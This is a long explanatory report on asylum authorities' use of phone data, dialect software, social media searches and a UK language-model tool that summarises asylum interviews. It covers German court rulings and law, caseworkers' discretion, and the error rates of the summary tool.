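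Phone data also contradicts applicants much less often than BAMF's other tools do. About 6% of usable phone results (2 in 32) are contradictions, compared with about a fifth of dialect reports and half of usable name analyses. The tools cover different groups of applicants, and caseworkers may want stronger evidence to call an origin refuted than to note that a dialect report didn't fit. Even so, the gap is another reason to suspect that most applicants flagged by the dialect tool are telling the truth.

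The 30% of readings that support applicants' claims may be a better argument for the practice than the 2% that refute them. An applicant from Mosul whose dialect report doesn't match their stated origin can point to years of photographs taken there. BAMF could get much of this benefit by letting applicants offer their phones voluntarily, but caseworkers might then hold it against those who didn't. Compulsory reading may also deter some false claims, but the published figures can't measure this effect because they count only people whose phones BAMF evaluated.

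### How readings go wrong

A senior officer told Scheel that the reports are mostly not meaningful. If an applicant bought the phone in Greece, for instance, it won't contain location data from the country of origin. Extraction errors can also produce a report that points to several countries. BAMF's form has a space for the date the applicant acquired the phone, which may help a caseworker distinguish a new phone from one the owner has wiped.

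If the kiosk doesn't recognise a phone, the official looks for a matching profile by serial number, then by model, and finally uses a generic profile. BAMF warns staff that the generic profile can miss relevant data and may produce an empty report. According to Jentsch Rechtsanwälte, some older devices don't work with the kiosk, and others yield only part of their data. A partial reading is probably more dangerous than an empty one, because the caseworker may not notice what is missing. If the kiosk recovered the Iraqi man's call log but missed the app he uses to talk to his mother, the charts could show hardly any ties to Iraq.

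Staff demand a phone even when the applicant says it belongs to someone else. They note the applicant's claim in the file, and if the caseworker later uses the report, the applicant can explain in the interview. If only the children in a family have phones, staff assign the phones to one of the parents. A teenage girl's contacts with friends she made in Turkey could then count as her father's.

Complete data from the applicant's own phone can mislead too. An Afghan who has lived in Iran for ten years will have Iranian contacts and photographs, and she may have an Iranian accent. Her phone and the dialect test could both point to Iran because she has lived there, so a caseworker shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

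Jentsch Rechtsanwälte notes that people who want to hide their origin can buy a phone for the purpose or delete the data on their old one. The readings are most likely to catch people who haven't prepared, such as a woman in Scheel's study who claimed to come from Turkmenistan but had many contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan. A well-prepared phone might even be among the 30% that support a claim.

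### The court rulings

Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, ruled on phone reading in *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023). The claimant had come to Berlin with her daughter and said she was Afghan and had lived in Iran for about ten years. She had no passport but handed in a tazkira, a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens confirming her daughter's nationality.

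When a woman applied for asylum in Germany on 15 May 2019, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) told her to unlock her phone, and a computer read it in less than an hour. That day, BAMF also recorded the results of its database checks, and the interpreter reported nothing unusual about her speech. A BAMF lawyer released the phone report 13 days later, calling the evaluation necessary and proportionate. BAMF refused her claim in August.

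Berlin's administrative court ruled in her favour on 1 June 2021. It found that BAMF had acted unlawfully by demanding her password and had no right to read and analyse the phone, store the report, release it or base the asylum decision on it. BAMF appealed directly to the federal court, which upheld the ruling on 16 February 2023.

The law at the time allowed BAMF to evaluate a phone only if this was necessary to establish identity and nationality and no milder means was available. A milder means is one that works equally well but intrudes less on a person's rights. The judges accepted that BAMF met the first condition, because a phone usually holds plenty of relevant data and the woman had no valid passport. But BAMF failed the second, because it hadn't first considered the three documents and database checks it had, or asking the interpreter about her speech.

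Her papers and the other checks only had to work as well as a phone report, which proves little. So it would not be enough for BAMF to object that a tazkira without biometric data also proves little. The judges added that, as far as they could see, BAMF had never used the phone data to settle any doubt about who she was. Scheel, however, writes that BAMF referred to the report when it refused her.

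The dispute that mattered most for other applicants was about the word "evaluation". BAMF argued that reading a phone came before evaluating it, so it could extract the data first and consider less intrusive means later. It said that considering them first would prevent officials from clarifying identity and nationality quickly, as parliament had intended. The federal court held that evaluation covered every step, including extraction, storage and the automatic report. BAMF therefore had to consider less intrusive means before it demanded a password.

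The Berlin court declared BAMF's actions unlawful in one woman's case, and the federal court ruled out routine extraction at registration under the law at the time. Neither court banned phone reading altogether. The case also exposed a weakness in the internal safeguard, since BAMF's lawyer had released a report that BAMF should not have produced.

### What German law has allowed since

The federal court based its ruling on the wording of the statute, which parliament changed a year later. The *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rückführung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) introduced the new text, which has applied since 27 February 2024 and treats reading and evaluating data as separate steps. BAMF may read devices and cloud services if it needs to establish someone's identity and nationality because they have no valid passport, passport substitute or other suitable identification. It has to rule out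 milder means before it evaluates the data, but not before it reads the data.

Only an official qualified as a judge may evaluate the data, and BAMF may not use anything it learns about the core of a person's private life. It must record each reading, evaluation and deletion in the asylum file, and delete the data as soon as it no longer needs them to establish identity or nationality. More documents now exempt applicants from a reading than in 2017, when the law named only a passport or passport substitute.

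The Act is stricter on applicants in other respects. Withholding a device is now a criminal offence. The offence doesn't mention passwords, but BAMF can ask telecommunications companies for access data. Under these rules, BAMF would probably read the Afghan woman's phone at once, since it doesn't accept a tazkira. Her other papers would matter only when a caseworker asked for the report.

The government's explanatory notes to the bill, which Jentsch Rechtsanwälte quotes, state that early reading "remains possible" and that the court's judgment made the changes necessary. A practical argument for separating reading from use is that the data are ready if other checks fail, the applicant has no time to delete anything before the interview, and caseworkers don't see the report until a lawyer has approved its use.

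Opponents object to the extraction itself. GFF criticised the bill for preserving routine reading after the court had found it unlawful. Germany's data protection commissioner (BfDI) again raised constitutional doubts in the *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rückführung* (2023). Jentsch Rechtsanwälte argues that the state now stores intimate data about people before it knows whether it needs the data. The firm also cites an October 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated official access to a phone as a serious intrusion, and concludes that a court should have to approve each reading. At present a BAMF employee decides whether to release the report, and nobody outside BAMF has to approve the extraction.

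By June 2025 the commissioner was considering a formal warning to BAMF for reading the phone of the firm's client when less intrusive means were available. The firm wanted the commissioner to ban phone readings altogether, but according to the letter, the commissioner did not agree that the law itself breached data protection rules. BAMF may therefore be at fault for individual readings even if the law allowing them stands.

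Germany's adaptation to the EU asylum pact left the rules on phones largely unchanged. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *GEAS-Anpassungsgesetz* (2026) doesn't amend the section on reading and evaluating devices. It provides that applicants' duties to cooperate under German law apply alongside those in the EU's new procedure regulation, and that EU law takes precedence over German asylum law where it applies directly. The names of the stages have changed. Informationsverbund Asyl und Migration's *Das GEAS-Anpassungsgesetz* (2026) explains that the formal application is now called the "lodging" of a claim. BAMF instructs staff to read a phone by this stage at the latest.

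German residence law contains a similar power to read phones, which authorities can also use to find out where they could return someone. In VG Bayreuth's *Klage gegen behördlich angeordnete Herausgabe sowie Auslesung und Auswertung eines Mobiltelefons* (2026), a Bavarian court upheld an order to surrender a phone because the person's identity had been unclear for decades and the authority had run out of less intrusive ways to establish it. The Afghan woman in Berlin, by contrast, had submitted three documents before anyone evaluated her phone.

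### Switzerland and Austria

A Swiss bill that went out for consultation in 2020 would have let the migration office evaluate applicants' devices only if it couldn't establish their identity another way, according to the government site admin.ch. UNHCR's *Stellungnahme zur Mitwirkungspflicht im Asylverfahren* (2020) reports that the stated aim was to ensure that asylum went to people who really needed it. The condition resembles the German rule as the federal court interpreted it in 2023.

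Austria's current provision allowing evaluation of applicants' devices has been in force since September 2018, according to the legal database JUSLINE. Police may copy and evaluate data from a seized device if the available evidence doesn't establish who the applicant is. They may also do so to reconstruct the journey and work out which country is responsible for the claim. A phone bought in Greece could be very informative for that purpose, even though it is almost no evidence of where its owner was born.

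## How caseworkers turn a clue into evidence

A phone report might show that an applicant has 20 contacts in Armenia, but a caseworker has to decide whether they cast doubt on her nationality and give reasons that a court will accept. In a study of the Berlin reception centre, published in the *Journal of Ethnic and Migration Studies* in 2024, Scheel argues that caseworkers keep their epistemic authority, and may even strengthen it, because only they can turn a tool's clues into legally relevant evidence.

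### Scheel's argument

Over two days in late 2019, Scheel watched staff at the centre take applicants through every stage of registration. The pandemic ruled out further visits, so he finished the fieldwork in 2021 with three long video interviews in which caseworkers described how they use the tools in practice. The study also draws on BAMF's instructions and training materials. Scheel saw how staff collect the data, but his account of its use in the main interview comes from the caseworkers and from court papers.

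The caseworkers clearly distinguished clues from evidence. One told Scheel that dialect results are not conclusive but offer clues that help to "confront and corner a person". Under BAMF's 2018 instructions, caseworkers must establish identity from everything known about the applicant. If a tool points to a different country, they must raise this in the interview and let the applicant clear it up. The Berlin court that ruled for the Afghan woman in 2021 also treated phone data only as clues.

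Scheel's theory comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and equipment produce knowledge together. It borrows Lucy Suchman's idea that equipment can shape what people do without taking over from them. Suppose an applicant shows a tazkira, an Afghan identity document, but most of the contacts on his phone are in India. The software can't choose between the document and the contacts, so the caseworker has to decide which to believe and explain in the decision letter why the other isn't credible. On this view, more data gives the caseworker more to interpret.

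It is harder to show that caseworkers strengthen their authority than that they keep it. One reason to think they strengthen it is that a caseworker with no training in phonetics can hardly overrule a linguist, whereas the dialect software that partly replaced linguists leaves the conclusion to the caseworker. But Scheel began the fieldwork two years after the tools were introduced and had no earlier observations for comparison. Josipovic (2025), in *The governmentalisation of personal digital archives in asylum procedures*, found that officials in Austria, Germany and Switzerland began using such archives before there were formal policies on examining smartphones. Some caseworkers may therefore have had this authority before the tools were introduced.

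### The woman from Turkmenistan

One of the caseworkers, whom Scheel calls R, described a woman who said she belonged to a persecuted Armenian minority in Turkmenistan. Her husband came from Armenia, but she said that she had never been there and had no contacts there. R expected a difficult interview. In such cases, he explained, it makes sense to begin by asking the applicant to switch off their phone. It sounds like an ordinary courtesy, but it reveals whether the applicant has a phone with them. The woman took hers out, and BAMF confiscated it and extracted the data. (BAMF's 2024 instruction forbids staff to take a phone by force.)

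The report showed many contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan, which fitted R's hunch. He ordered a Turkmen interpreter and asked the woman "origin questions", which anyone from the country should be able to answer. He asked her to name the current and previous presidents and to explain the previous president's title, Türkmenbaşy, which means "leader of the Turkmen". He also asked where the capital, Ashgabat, is and what a dutar and a ghijak are (both are musical instruments). He waited until near the end to ask why someone from Turkmenistan had so many contacts in Armenia.

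R told Scheel that it is better to let people talk first and see what they come up with. If the woman had known about the report from the start, she could have said that the contacts were her husband's relatives, and they would have been weak evidence of where she came from. Because R didn't mention the report until she had denied having any contacts, they showed that she had said something false, which was fairly strong evidence about her honesty.

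R looks for three arguments in each case and ends the interview when he has them. In his letter to this woman, he wrote that she didn't speak Turkmen, that she couldn't explain where the capital was despite claiming to have lived there since birth, and that she knew nothing about the country. He added that, given the phone data, BAMF had to assume she was an Armenian citizen.

The three arguments don't depend on the phone, and some are stronger than others. An Armenian family in Turkmenistan might well speak Armenian or Russian at home, but it's hard to explain how someone could grow up in a country without knowing where its capital is. R needed the phone data to go from "not from Turkmenistan" to "from Armenia". This step is weaker, because contacts show whom a person knows and are weak evidence of her citizenship.

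Berlin's administrative court upheld the deportation order and the rejection of the woman's claim as "obviously unfounded". R had mentioned the phone data after his three arguments, but in the passage Scheel quotes, the judges made it a main ground for disbelieving her. They held that she had given false details on a crucial point, her relations to Armenia, because the data showed more than 20 contacts there.

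### The case for delegation

Scheel is replying to critics who think officials are handing decisions to machines. The journalist Anna Biselli wrote in 2017 that authorities were increasingly doing this with decisions about refugees' fates, and Scheel places work by the legal scholars Ana Beduschi and Petra Molnar in the same debate. He objects that such accounts often rely on desk research and accept what vendors say their technology can do.

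None of BAMF's three tools issues a decision, so the critics' claim is not literally true of Germany. According to *Robodeport or surveillance fantasy?*, a 2001 amendment to Australian law did allow the minister to arrange for computer programs to make migration decisions, although the guidance at the time ruled this out for cancelling visas.

But officials can delegate a judgement to software even when a person signs the decision. If the phone software's summary conflicts with what the applicant says, the applicant has to explain why. If the caseworker finds the explanation implausible, the summary stands. The summary is therefore the default, and the applicant has to overturn it without knowing how the software works. Alajak, Ozkul and colleagues report critics' concern that this lack of transparency could make the procedure unfair. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output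 without enough checking, would make the default even harder to overturn.

R's case doesn't fit this version either. He wanted the woman's phone because he already doubted her, and he would probably have refused her even without the report. But BAMF usually has the reports ready before the main interview, so a caseworker with no doubts of their own may read that an applicant's speech is 70% likely to be from another country. R's case can't show how that caseworker would respond, because he was suspicious from the start.

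### How a clue steers an interview

A report from dialect software can change the outcome of a case even if no caseworker treats it as proof. Suppose two truthful applicants from the same town give equally good accounts, and the software wrongly flags one of them. The caseworker asks the unflagged applicant 10 questions about the town and the flagged applicant 20. Each has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. The chance of at least three wrong answers is 7% with 10 questions and 32% with 20. A caseworker who needs three arguments against an applicant is therefore more than four times as likely to find them for the flagged one.

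The numbers are invented, and a fair caseworker would count the right answers as well as the wrong ones. But an applicant who is asked more questions because of a flag has more chances to make a mistake. The decision letter could then list three wrong answers about the town without mentioning the software.

In this example the caseworker chose the questions, judged the answers and wrote the reasons, so by Scheel's standard the caseworker kept full authority. Yet an honest applicant may have lost the case because a program misidentified an accent and the caseworker passed on the mistake. Scheel's study is mostly about who interprets the output, while the critics worry largely about whether the program's mistakes affect decisions.

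Caseworkers can also use a report to appear to know more than they do. R told Scheel that applicants usually have no idea what BAMF has taken from their phones. He might ask someone why they have called home only four times since reaching Germany, what they did in the Netherlands and who their five contacts there are. People then assume he knows everything, and some start to "open up". The tactic would probably work less well if applicants could read the report first.

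Caseworkers can turn a clue into evidence without software. *Regular matters*, a study of a Swiss asylum office, describes how caseworkers rely on gut feelings to judge credibility and feel a need to "dig deep". A hunch can lead to 20 questions as easily as a software flag about an applicant's dialect can, although a program makes the same kind of mistake in every office that uses it.

### Wedding photographs in Iceland

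Icelandic officials can't confiscate a phone without its owner's consent, so they search for applicants on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. For *The Role of Social Media as Evidence in Asylum Procedures in Iceland*, Þorkelsdóttir (2021) interviewed three officials at the Directorate of Immigration, one at the appeals board and four Red Cross lawyers who represented applicants. The sample is small, but only about 30 officials decide asylum claims in Iceland.

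The officials had no written guidelines on social media. Some did a quick check in most cases, while others didn't consider it standard. Those at the Directorate used their personal accounts. One became more reluctant to search after an applicant seemed to recognise her in a grocery store. She guessed that Facebook had suggested her to him as a friend. So whether a clue turned up depended partly on which official got the case.

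The caseworkers all arranged another interview if a social media profile contradicted the applicant's account. In one case, a married couple from South Asia said that the wife's father and brothers had threatened them for marrying against their families' wishes. The official, whom Þorkelsdóttir calls Ísak, found their story very plausible until he looked at their Facebook pages. There he saw photographs of their parents and siblings smiling at the wedding, and friendly comments from both families. When Ísak showed them the photographs, the couple said that the threats came from other people, but the authorities didn't believe them.

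Unlike R, Ísak had no doubts at first, but the photographs changed his mind about the case. Relatives can smile at a wedding and make threats later, so the photographs alone didn't disprove the story. The couple's new version of it weakened their claim more than the photographs did. Ísak said such reversals were extremely rare. The case shows that a clue can nearly decide a claim without any automation, since a person found the photographs and worked out what they implied.

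Officials sometimes disregard a clue. The profile of a man who had fled harassment for being gay listed him as interested in women, but Ísak ignored this because the man's relatives could probably see the page. Whether a profile harms an applicant can therefore depend on whether the official can think of an innocent explanation for it. Þorkelsdóttir notes that a 2021 study of Danish cases by Andreassen reached conflicting findings on how officials assess such evidence.

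The officials ranked social media below the applicant's testimony, official documents and country information. They were sceptical of social media evidence they found themselves, and even more sceptical of what applicants submitted. One experienced official could hardly remember a case in which social media evidence from the applicant had helped. They had some reason for this. Ísak once checked a newspaper article about an applicant's feud with his in-laws against the newspaper's Facebook page, and found the same issue there without the article. But this scepticism also makes it hard for honest applicants to convince officials with screenshots of real threats.

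The lawyers told Þorkelsdóttir that written decisions rarely mentioned social media. As a result, they couldn't tell how often officials used it, and they found the decisions harder to challenge. If a clue leads to a contradiction in an interview, the official can cite the contradiction and leave out the clue. Counting references to phones or profiles in decision letters would therefore underestimate their influence.

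### Phone data in Denmark

Denmark's asylum authorities have more power to look at private data. Nielsen's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Encoding Care in Casework*, draws on fieldwork with a Red Cross team at a centre for refused applicants and with the Danish Refugee Council's legal team, and on interviews with caseworkers at the Danish Immigration Service. In one of its papers, Nielsen, Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen and Naja Holten Møller report that officials use phone data in about 20% of asylum cases. Officials use it at every stage of the procedure and even after a person has received asylum.

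The paper describes this data as "back-up" for credibility assessments, which sounds much like Scheel's clues, but it also concludes that phone data has become indispensable to the work. Both descriptions can be true if caseworkers rarely base a decision on phone data but would struggle to settle some cases without it. If so, calling phone reading an auxiliary tool, as some of the German caseworkers do, would be misleading.

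Nielsen also found that Red Cross staff and the Refugee Council's lawyers help turn information into evidence. They explain to applicants which facts matter legally and look out for new information that could change a case. Without this help, some files would be incomplete. The Immigration Service uses phone data in an opaque and unsystematic way, so the staff and lawyers don't clearly understand when, how or why it does so. They therefore can't help applicants prepare for questions about a phone report as they can for questions about a militia.

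A caseworker's conclusion can also remain in the data after the case is closed. Nielsen's project worked with about 8,000 published appeal decisions and roughly 30,000 other files, and the thesis warns against treating such collections as neutral, because caseworkers chose what went into them. If R's case were in one of them, the woman might appear simply as an Armenian citizen, and someone analysing the data later might not learn that this was inferred from her contacts.

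### What would count against each account

It is hard to say what would refute Scheel's account. A caseworker always writes the decision letter, so one can always say that the caseworker turned the clue into evidence, even if they only copied out a percentage. The account becomes testable if authority requires that caseworkers can decide against a tool's output and sometimes do. The German caseworkers who ignored the name analysis meet this condition for that tool. The account would be weakened if researchers found that applicants' explanations almost never outweighed a phone or dialect report, or that caseworkers could give no reason for doubting someone except a mismatch with the report.

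If the delegation account is right, decisions should follow the tool's output. To test this, researchers could give many caseworkers the same file with a randomly chosen dialect report, then compare the questions they planned to ask and the decisions they reached. If a conflicting report changed neither the questions nor the decisions, the critics would be wrong about that tool. If it led to more refusals even though the caseworkers never cited it, Scheel would be right that they do the interpreting, but the critics' worry about the result would also be justified.

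Until someone runs such a test, Scheel's study can show that some caseworkers question the tools' output and decide for themselves what it means, but not how many do. He interviewed staff, who have a professional interest in saying that they are in charge. R's case isn't typical, because by Scheel's account it was one of the few in which phone data helped to refute a stated origin. The fieldwork also ended before the 2023 judgment and the 2024 Act changed the rules on phones. *Encountering the digital border*, a study of phone screening in the Netherlands, draws on 22 interviews and on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. The interviewees include people who had been through the asylum procedure, and who may remember a confrontation over a phone report differently from the caseworker.

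R planned the questions and the order of an interview around one of BAMF's phone reports. Although this example comes from a small study, it means BAMF couldn't credibly claim that the reports don't change how officials make decisions at all. *Revisiting 'who gets in'*, which examines how immigration software affects officers' discretion, reports that Canada's government makes that claim about its own new software.

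### Applicants as unreliable witnesses

Scheel criticizes the tools for their effect on applicants. R and his colleagues call a person with no papers and no match in a biometric database a "blank sheet", and they see nothing to support what such a person says. Scheel argues that this treats the applicant's word as worthless from the start, and that authorities then use their distrust to justify taking data from the applicant's voice and phone.

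The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they otherwise would because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. A caseworker commits this injustice if he would believe an aid worker's description of a street in Mosul but doubts the same description from an applicant simply because he thinks applicants lie. He wrongs the applicant as someone who knows the street and can tell others about it.

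Scheel calls the result "epistemic domination". The state takes data from applicants and uses it to overrule them, and it generally believes them only if the data match their account. This fits his claim that caseworkers keep or gain authority, since it is the applicants who lose it. The term fits the phone figures less well, because usable reports support the stated origin far more often than they refute it. Scheel would presumably answer that in those cases the caseworker believes the phone rather than the applicant.

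In *Presumption of dishonesty*, Song and van den Berg (2025) treat the presumption that asylum seekers are dishonest as an epistemic injustice towards them. Privacy International makes a similar complaint about surveillance technology in *At the border, asylum seekers are "guilty until proven innocent"*. A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) criticises authorities for valuing digital data above personal testimony, and notes that refusing to cooperate can damage an applicant's credibility even though it isn't in itself a ground for rejection. In the Netherlands, where the law requires device checks for all adult applicants, officials may treat a claim as manifestly unfounded if the applicant obstructed efforts to verify their identity.

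Distrust can also lead applicants to behave in ways that seem to justify it. An applicant with a good claim who expects officials to doubt her may fill gaps in her memory with invented details, or hand over a borrowed phone with little on it. If the caseworker notices, he has another example of an applicant lying. Scheel, following Rebecca Hamlin, calls this a "credibility paradox". He sees such tactics as attempts to regain some control over what officials know about the applicant. But she may lose a good claim over a lie she didn't need to tell.

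The obvious reply to Scheel is that authorities have to verify claims, because refugee status depends on facts about a person's country and past. An official who accepted every account would protect some people who are in no danger. A bank that asks every customer for identification isn't calling any of them a liar. This answers the claim that checking is unjust in itself. Injustice, as Fricker defines it, requires prejudice, and a rule that applies to everyone without papers need not involve any.

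The reply doesn't address how caseworkers weigh the results. Some liars escape detection, but a caseworker who knows how seldom phone reports refute a stated origin has good reason to give the next applicant without papers some credit. A caseworker who still gives none is more distrustful than the evidence warrants. The Icelandic officials' greater suspicion of evidence from applicants raises a similar problem. The risk of forgery is a reason to check a screenshot, but it doesn't justify dismissing real threats because other people have faked theirs.

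Authorities could also verify claims without surprising applicants with the results. R has a good reason to hold the phone report back, since a liar who saw it first could adapt her story. But a caseworker could take the applicant's full account, then hand over the report and allow a few days for a written answer. A liar would already have committed to her story, and an honest applicant would have time to find out whose numbers were on her phone.

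Scheel's argument about distrust doesn't support his conclusion that the tools should not exist, because he accepts that the distrust is older than the technology. Distrust also arises in disputes where the dialect software can't be used because it doesn't cover Russian. Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies' *Epistemic and Ontic Injustice in Asylum Law* (2026) finds epistemic injustice in German court rulings on Russians who fled military service. Of 6,374 Russian men of roughly military age who applied between early 2022 and April 2025, 349 received refugee status or subsidiary protection. This doesn't prove that officials disbelieved the rest, because avoiding a draft often fails the legal test even if the account is true. If BAMF gave up its tools, it would stop searching the phones of truthful applicants, but its caseworkers would still have to decide whether to believe them.

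## Summarising asylum interviews with a language model

Caseworkers decide whether to believe an applicant largely from the transcript of the main interview, which in the UK can run to 50 pages or more. Since 27 April 2026, the Home Office has also given them a summary to read alongside it. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a large language model to write the summary from the transcript. ACS rewrites the applicant's own account, on which most asylum claims depend. It adds no new information about the applicant, unlike BAMF's tools, which add items such as a dialect probability or a map of photographs to the file.

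### From transcript to summary

The process starts with an ordinary interview and a written record of the questions and answers. In an April 2026 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the asylum minister, said the Home Office does not use AI to transcribe interviews. If the interpreter chose the wrong word or the official missed part of an answer, the mistake is already in the text that the tool receives.

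The model receives the transcript and a prompt, a set of written instructions on what to extract and how to present it. The Home Office developed ACS with the company Methods Analytics, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office has publicly referred to it only as "a Large Language Model", as Illingworth points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

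The department has also refused to publish the prompt. An instruction to list the main events in date order would produce a very different summary from an instruction to list everything that might support or weaken the claim, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the real prompt. Illingworth wrote a substitute prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how the output varies. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two applicants who gave identical interviews could get different summaries.

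The caseworker receives the summary as a separate document. In the 2024 pilot, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider this later.

Ministers say the tool can't decide a claim. They cite the "human in the loop" principle, under which a person must take or approve any decision that a tool contributes to. Norris told Parliament in another answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, that caseworkers must also read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. If they do, a bad summary should cause little harm, because they will also have read what the applicant said.

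### How an accurate summary can mislead

Suppose the man from Iraq had claimed asylum in the UK. The record of his interview, which is invented here, includes these answers.

| Question number | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| 31 | The militia came to my father's house in March. I was not there. My brother told me by phone. |
| 32 | They came again in April and I was at home. I got out over the roof. |
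| 47 | At the first interview the officer told me to be brief, so I only told her about the time I saw them myself. |
| 52 | I went back to work for two weeks because my boss owed me three months' pay. I slept in the storeroom and did not go home. |

A model might summarise them as follows: "Militia members came to the family home in March and April. The claimant escaped over the roof. At screening he mentioned only one visit. He returned to work for two weeks before leaving Iraq."

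Each sentence in the summary has a basis in the transcript, but the summary omits answer 47. A caseworker who reads only the summary sees an applicant who described one visit at screening and two at the main interview, and such inconsistency is a common reason for disbelieving applicants. Answer 47 contains an explanation for the discrepancy, which the caseworker could accept or reject. The explanation is plausible, since Tuckett found interviews in which British caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers.

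The omission could decide the case. In the earlier example, a caseworker who thought there was a 40% chance that the armed men had come put the man's overall risk of persecution at 20%. If the unexplained inconsistency lowered that 40% to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 7.5%, below the 10% chance that the Upper Tribunal treats as enough.

The summary also merges the two visits, so the man seems to have been at home for both. If he tells a judge a year later that he heard about the March visit from his brother, he will appear to have changed his story. The summary also makes him sound unafraid by saying that he went back to his job, without mentioning that he hid in a storeroom until he got his wages, a detail that makes him sound frightened and short of money.

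A model can also insert something the applicant never said, such as a wrong date. A caseworker may notice this, because the transcript will contradict it. An omission is harder to spot because, as Illingworth notes, people can't see that something is missing unless they already know it should be there. The applicant would know, but the Home Office doesn't show applicants the summary or tell them it exists.

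A tired caseworker skimming a long transcript might also overlook an answer. A fair test of ACS would therefore compare caseworkers who have a summary with caseworkers who have only the transcript.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports an attempt at this comparison in two of the department's decision-making units. The Home Office chose these units because they were available and warned that they might not represent the others. The trial had two eight-week phases. In the first, in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used ACS and 15 worked as usual. In the second, in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, or about three per person in each phase.

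#### Time

Caseworkers using ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This implies that the average review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

Staff reported the times themselves, and the Home Office did not publish a margin of error or explain how it assigned people to the two groups. For its other language-model tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), which searches country information, it reported that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and claim types, but it reported no such check for ACS. A few very long interviews among the 95 comparison cases could therefore account for some of the difference.

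The test group may also have had easier cases. Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. If long or confused interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the test group was left with quicker cases. The effect is probably small, because even if the removed cases would have taken 110 minutes each, leaving them out would cut the average by only about four minutes. Some of the 23-minute saving is probably real.

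#### Quality

Reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks, to examine a sample of decisions from each group. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers attributed none of the failures to ACS. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor worsened decisions.

Even if a sample of this kind could detect changed decisions, this result covers only summaries that a specialist had already approved. The pilot therefore can't show what happens when a caseworker receives a summary that a specialist would have removed. In April 2026, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers once ACS was in general use. In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Norris cited the duty to read all evidence, the existing quality checks and an inbox for reporting errors, but did not mention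 anyone checking summaries before caseworkers received them.

#### What caseworkers thought

After the first phase, 26 of the 60 test-group caseworkers answered a survey. Only six people answered after the second phase, and the Home Office excluded their responses. Based on the published percentages, about 20 of the 26 felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 17 would keep using it. Only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in it.

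Those six people are often quoted as a percentage. The Open Rights Group writes that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tool. When an MP asked about error rates, Norris gave the same figure in an answer that Parallel Parliament also published. The figure measures caseworkers' confidence, which may not match how often the summaries are wrong.

According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), the news service Context reported that half of the caseworkers who tested ACS said it had given them incorrect information. The Home Office's published evaluation does not include this figure. If the figure is right, the specialists must have missed some errors, because these caseworkers saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check.

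The unpublished evaluation material might settle the matter, but the Home Office refused a request for information about how it had evaluated the pilots. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in the ICO decision *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

### What checks since April 2026 have found

Home Office specialists check some of the summaries the tool produces in general use. The department disclosed the results for April to July 2026 in response to freedom of information requests. Illingworth reports that specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed.

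That leaves 19 summaries without a result. Specialists send any summary that fails or is flagged to a second review, so the 19 may have been flagged without failing. But together with the 45 failures they would make 64, and the second review covered only 56. Perhaps eight were still waiting, but this is a guess. The failure rate is 24% if the 19 are left out and 32% if they all failed.

Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. The Open Rights Group divides these 30 by the original 203 to get a rate of 15%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. This is reasonable if all 56 came from the original sample. The second reviewers would then have cleared 26 of them, and 15% would be the better estimate of how many summaries fail on closer review. The two rates come from successive checks of the same summaries,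 so they can't be added together.

#### How much the sample can show

The Open Rights Group states in its online summary that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS generated. The 0.3% figure is based on Illingworth's estimate that the department processed about 70,000 cases over the period, calculated from an average of 17,515 a month.

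The real share is probably higher, because ACS came into general use only on 27 April, near the end of the first month counted. With three months' cases instead of four, the share would be 0.4%. Some cases that officials handled in May also may not have had an interview transcript ready to summarise.

The precision of a sample depends more on the number of items checked than on their share of the total. If the specialists drew the 203 summaries at random, the first-stage failure rate for all summaries is probably between 16% and 28%, whether ACS wrote 20,000 or 70,000 of them.

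The disclosed figures don't show how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. The 22% figure is too high if they mostly picked summaries that looked suspicious, and too low if they mostly picked summaries of short, simple interviews. They can't have relied much on complaints from caseworkers, who sent only seven reports to the feedback inbox in four months. The Home Office could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its sampling method and the total number of summaries.

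#### How specialists mark a summary

The marking form has five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two grounds. In a September 2026 disclosure that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office says a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it two or below for consistency with the facts in the transcript.

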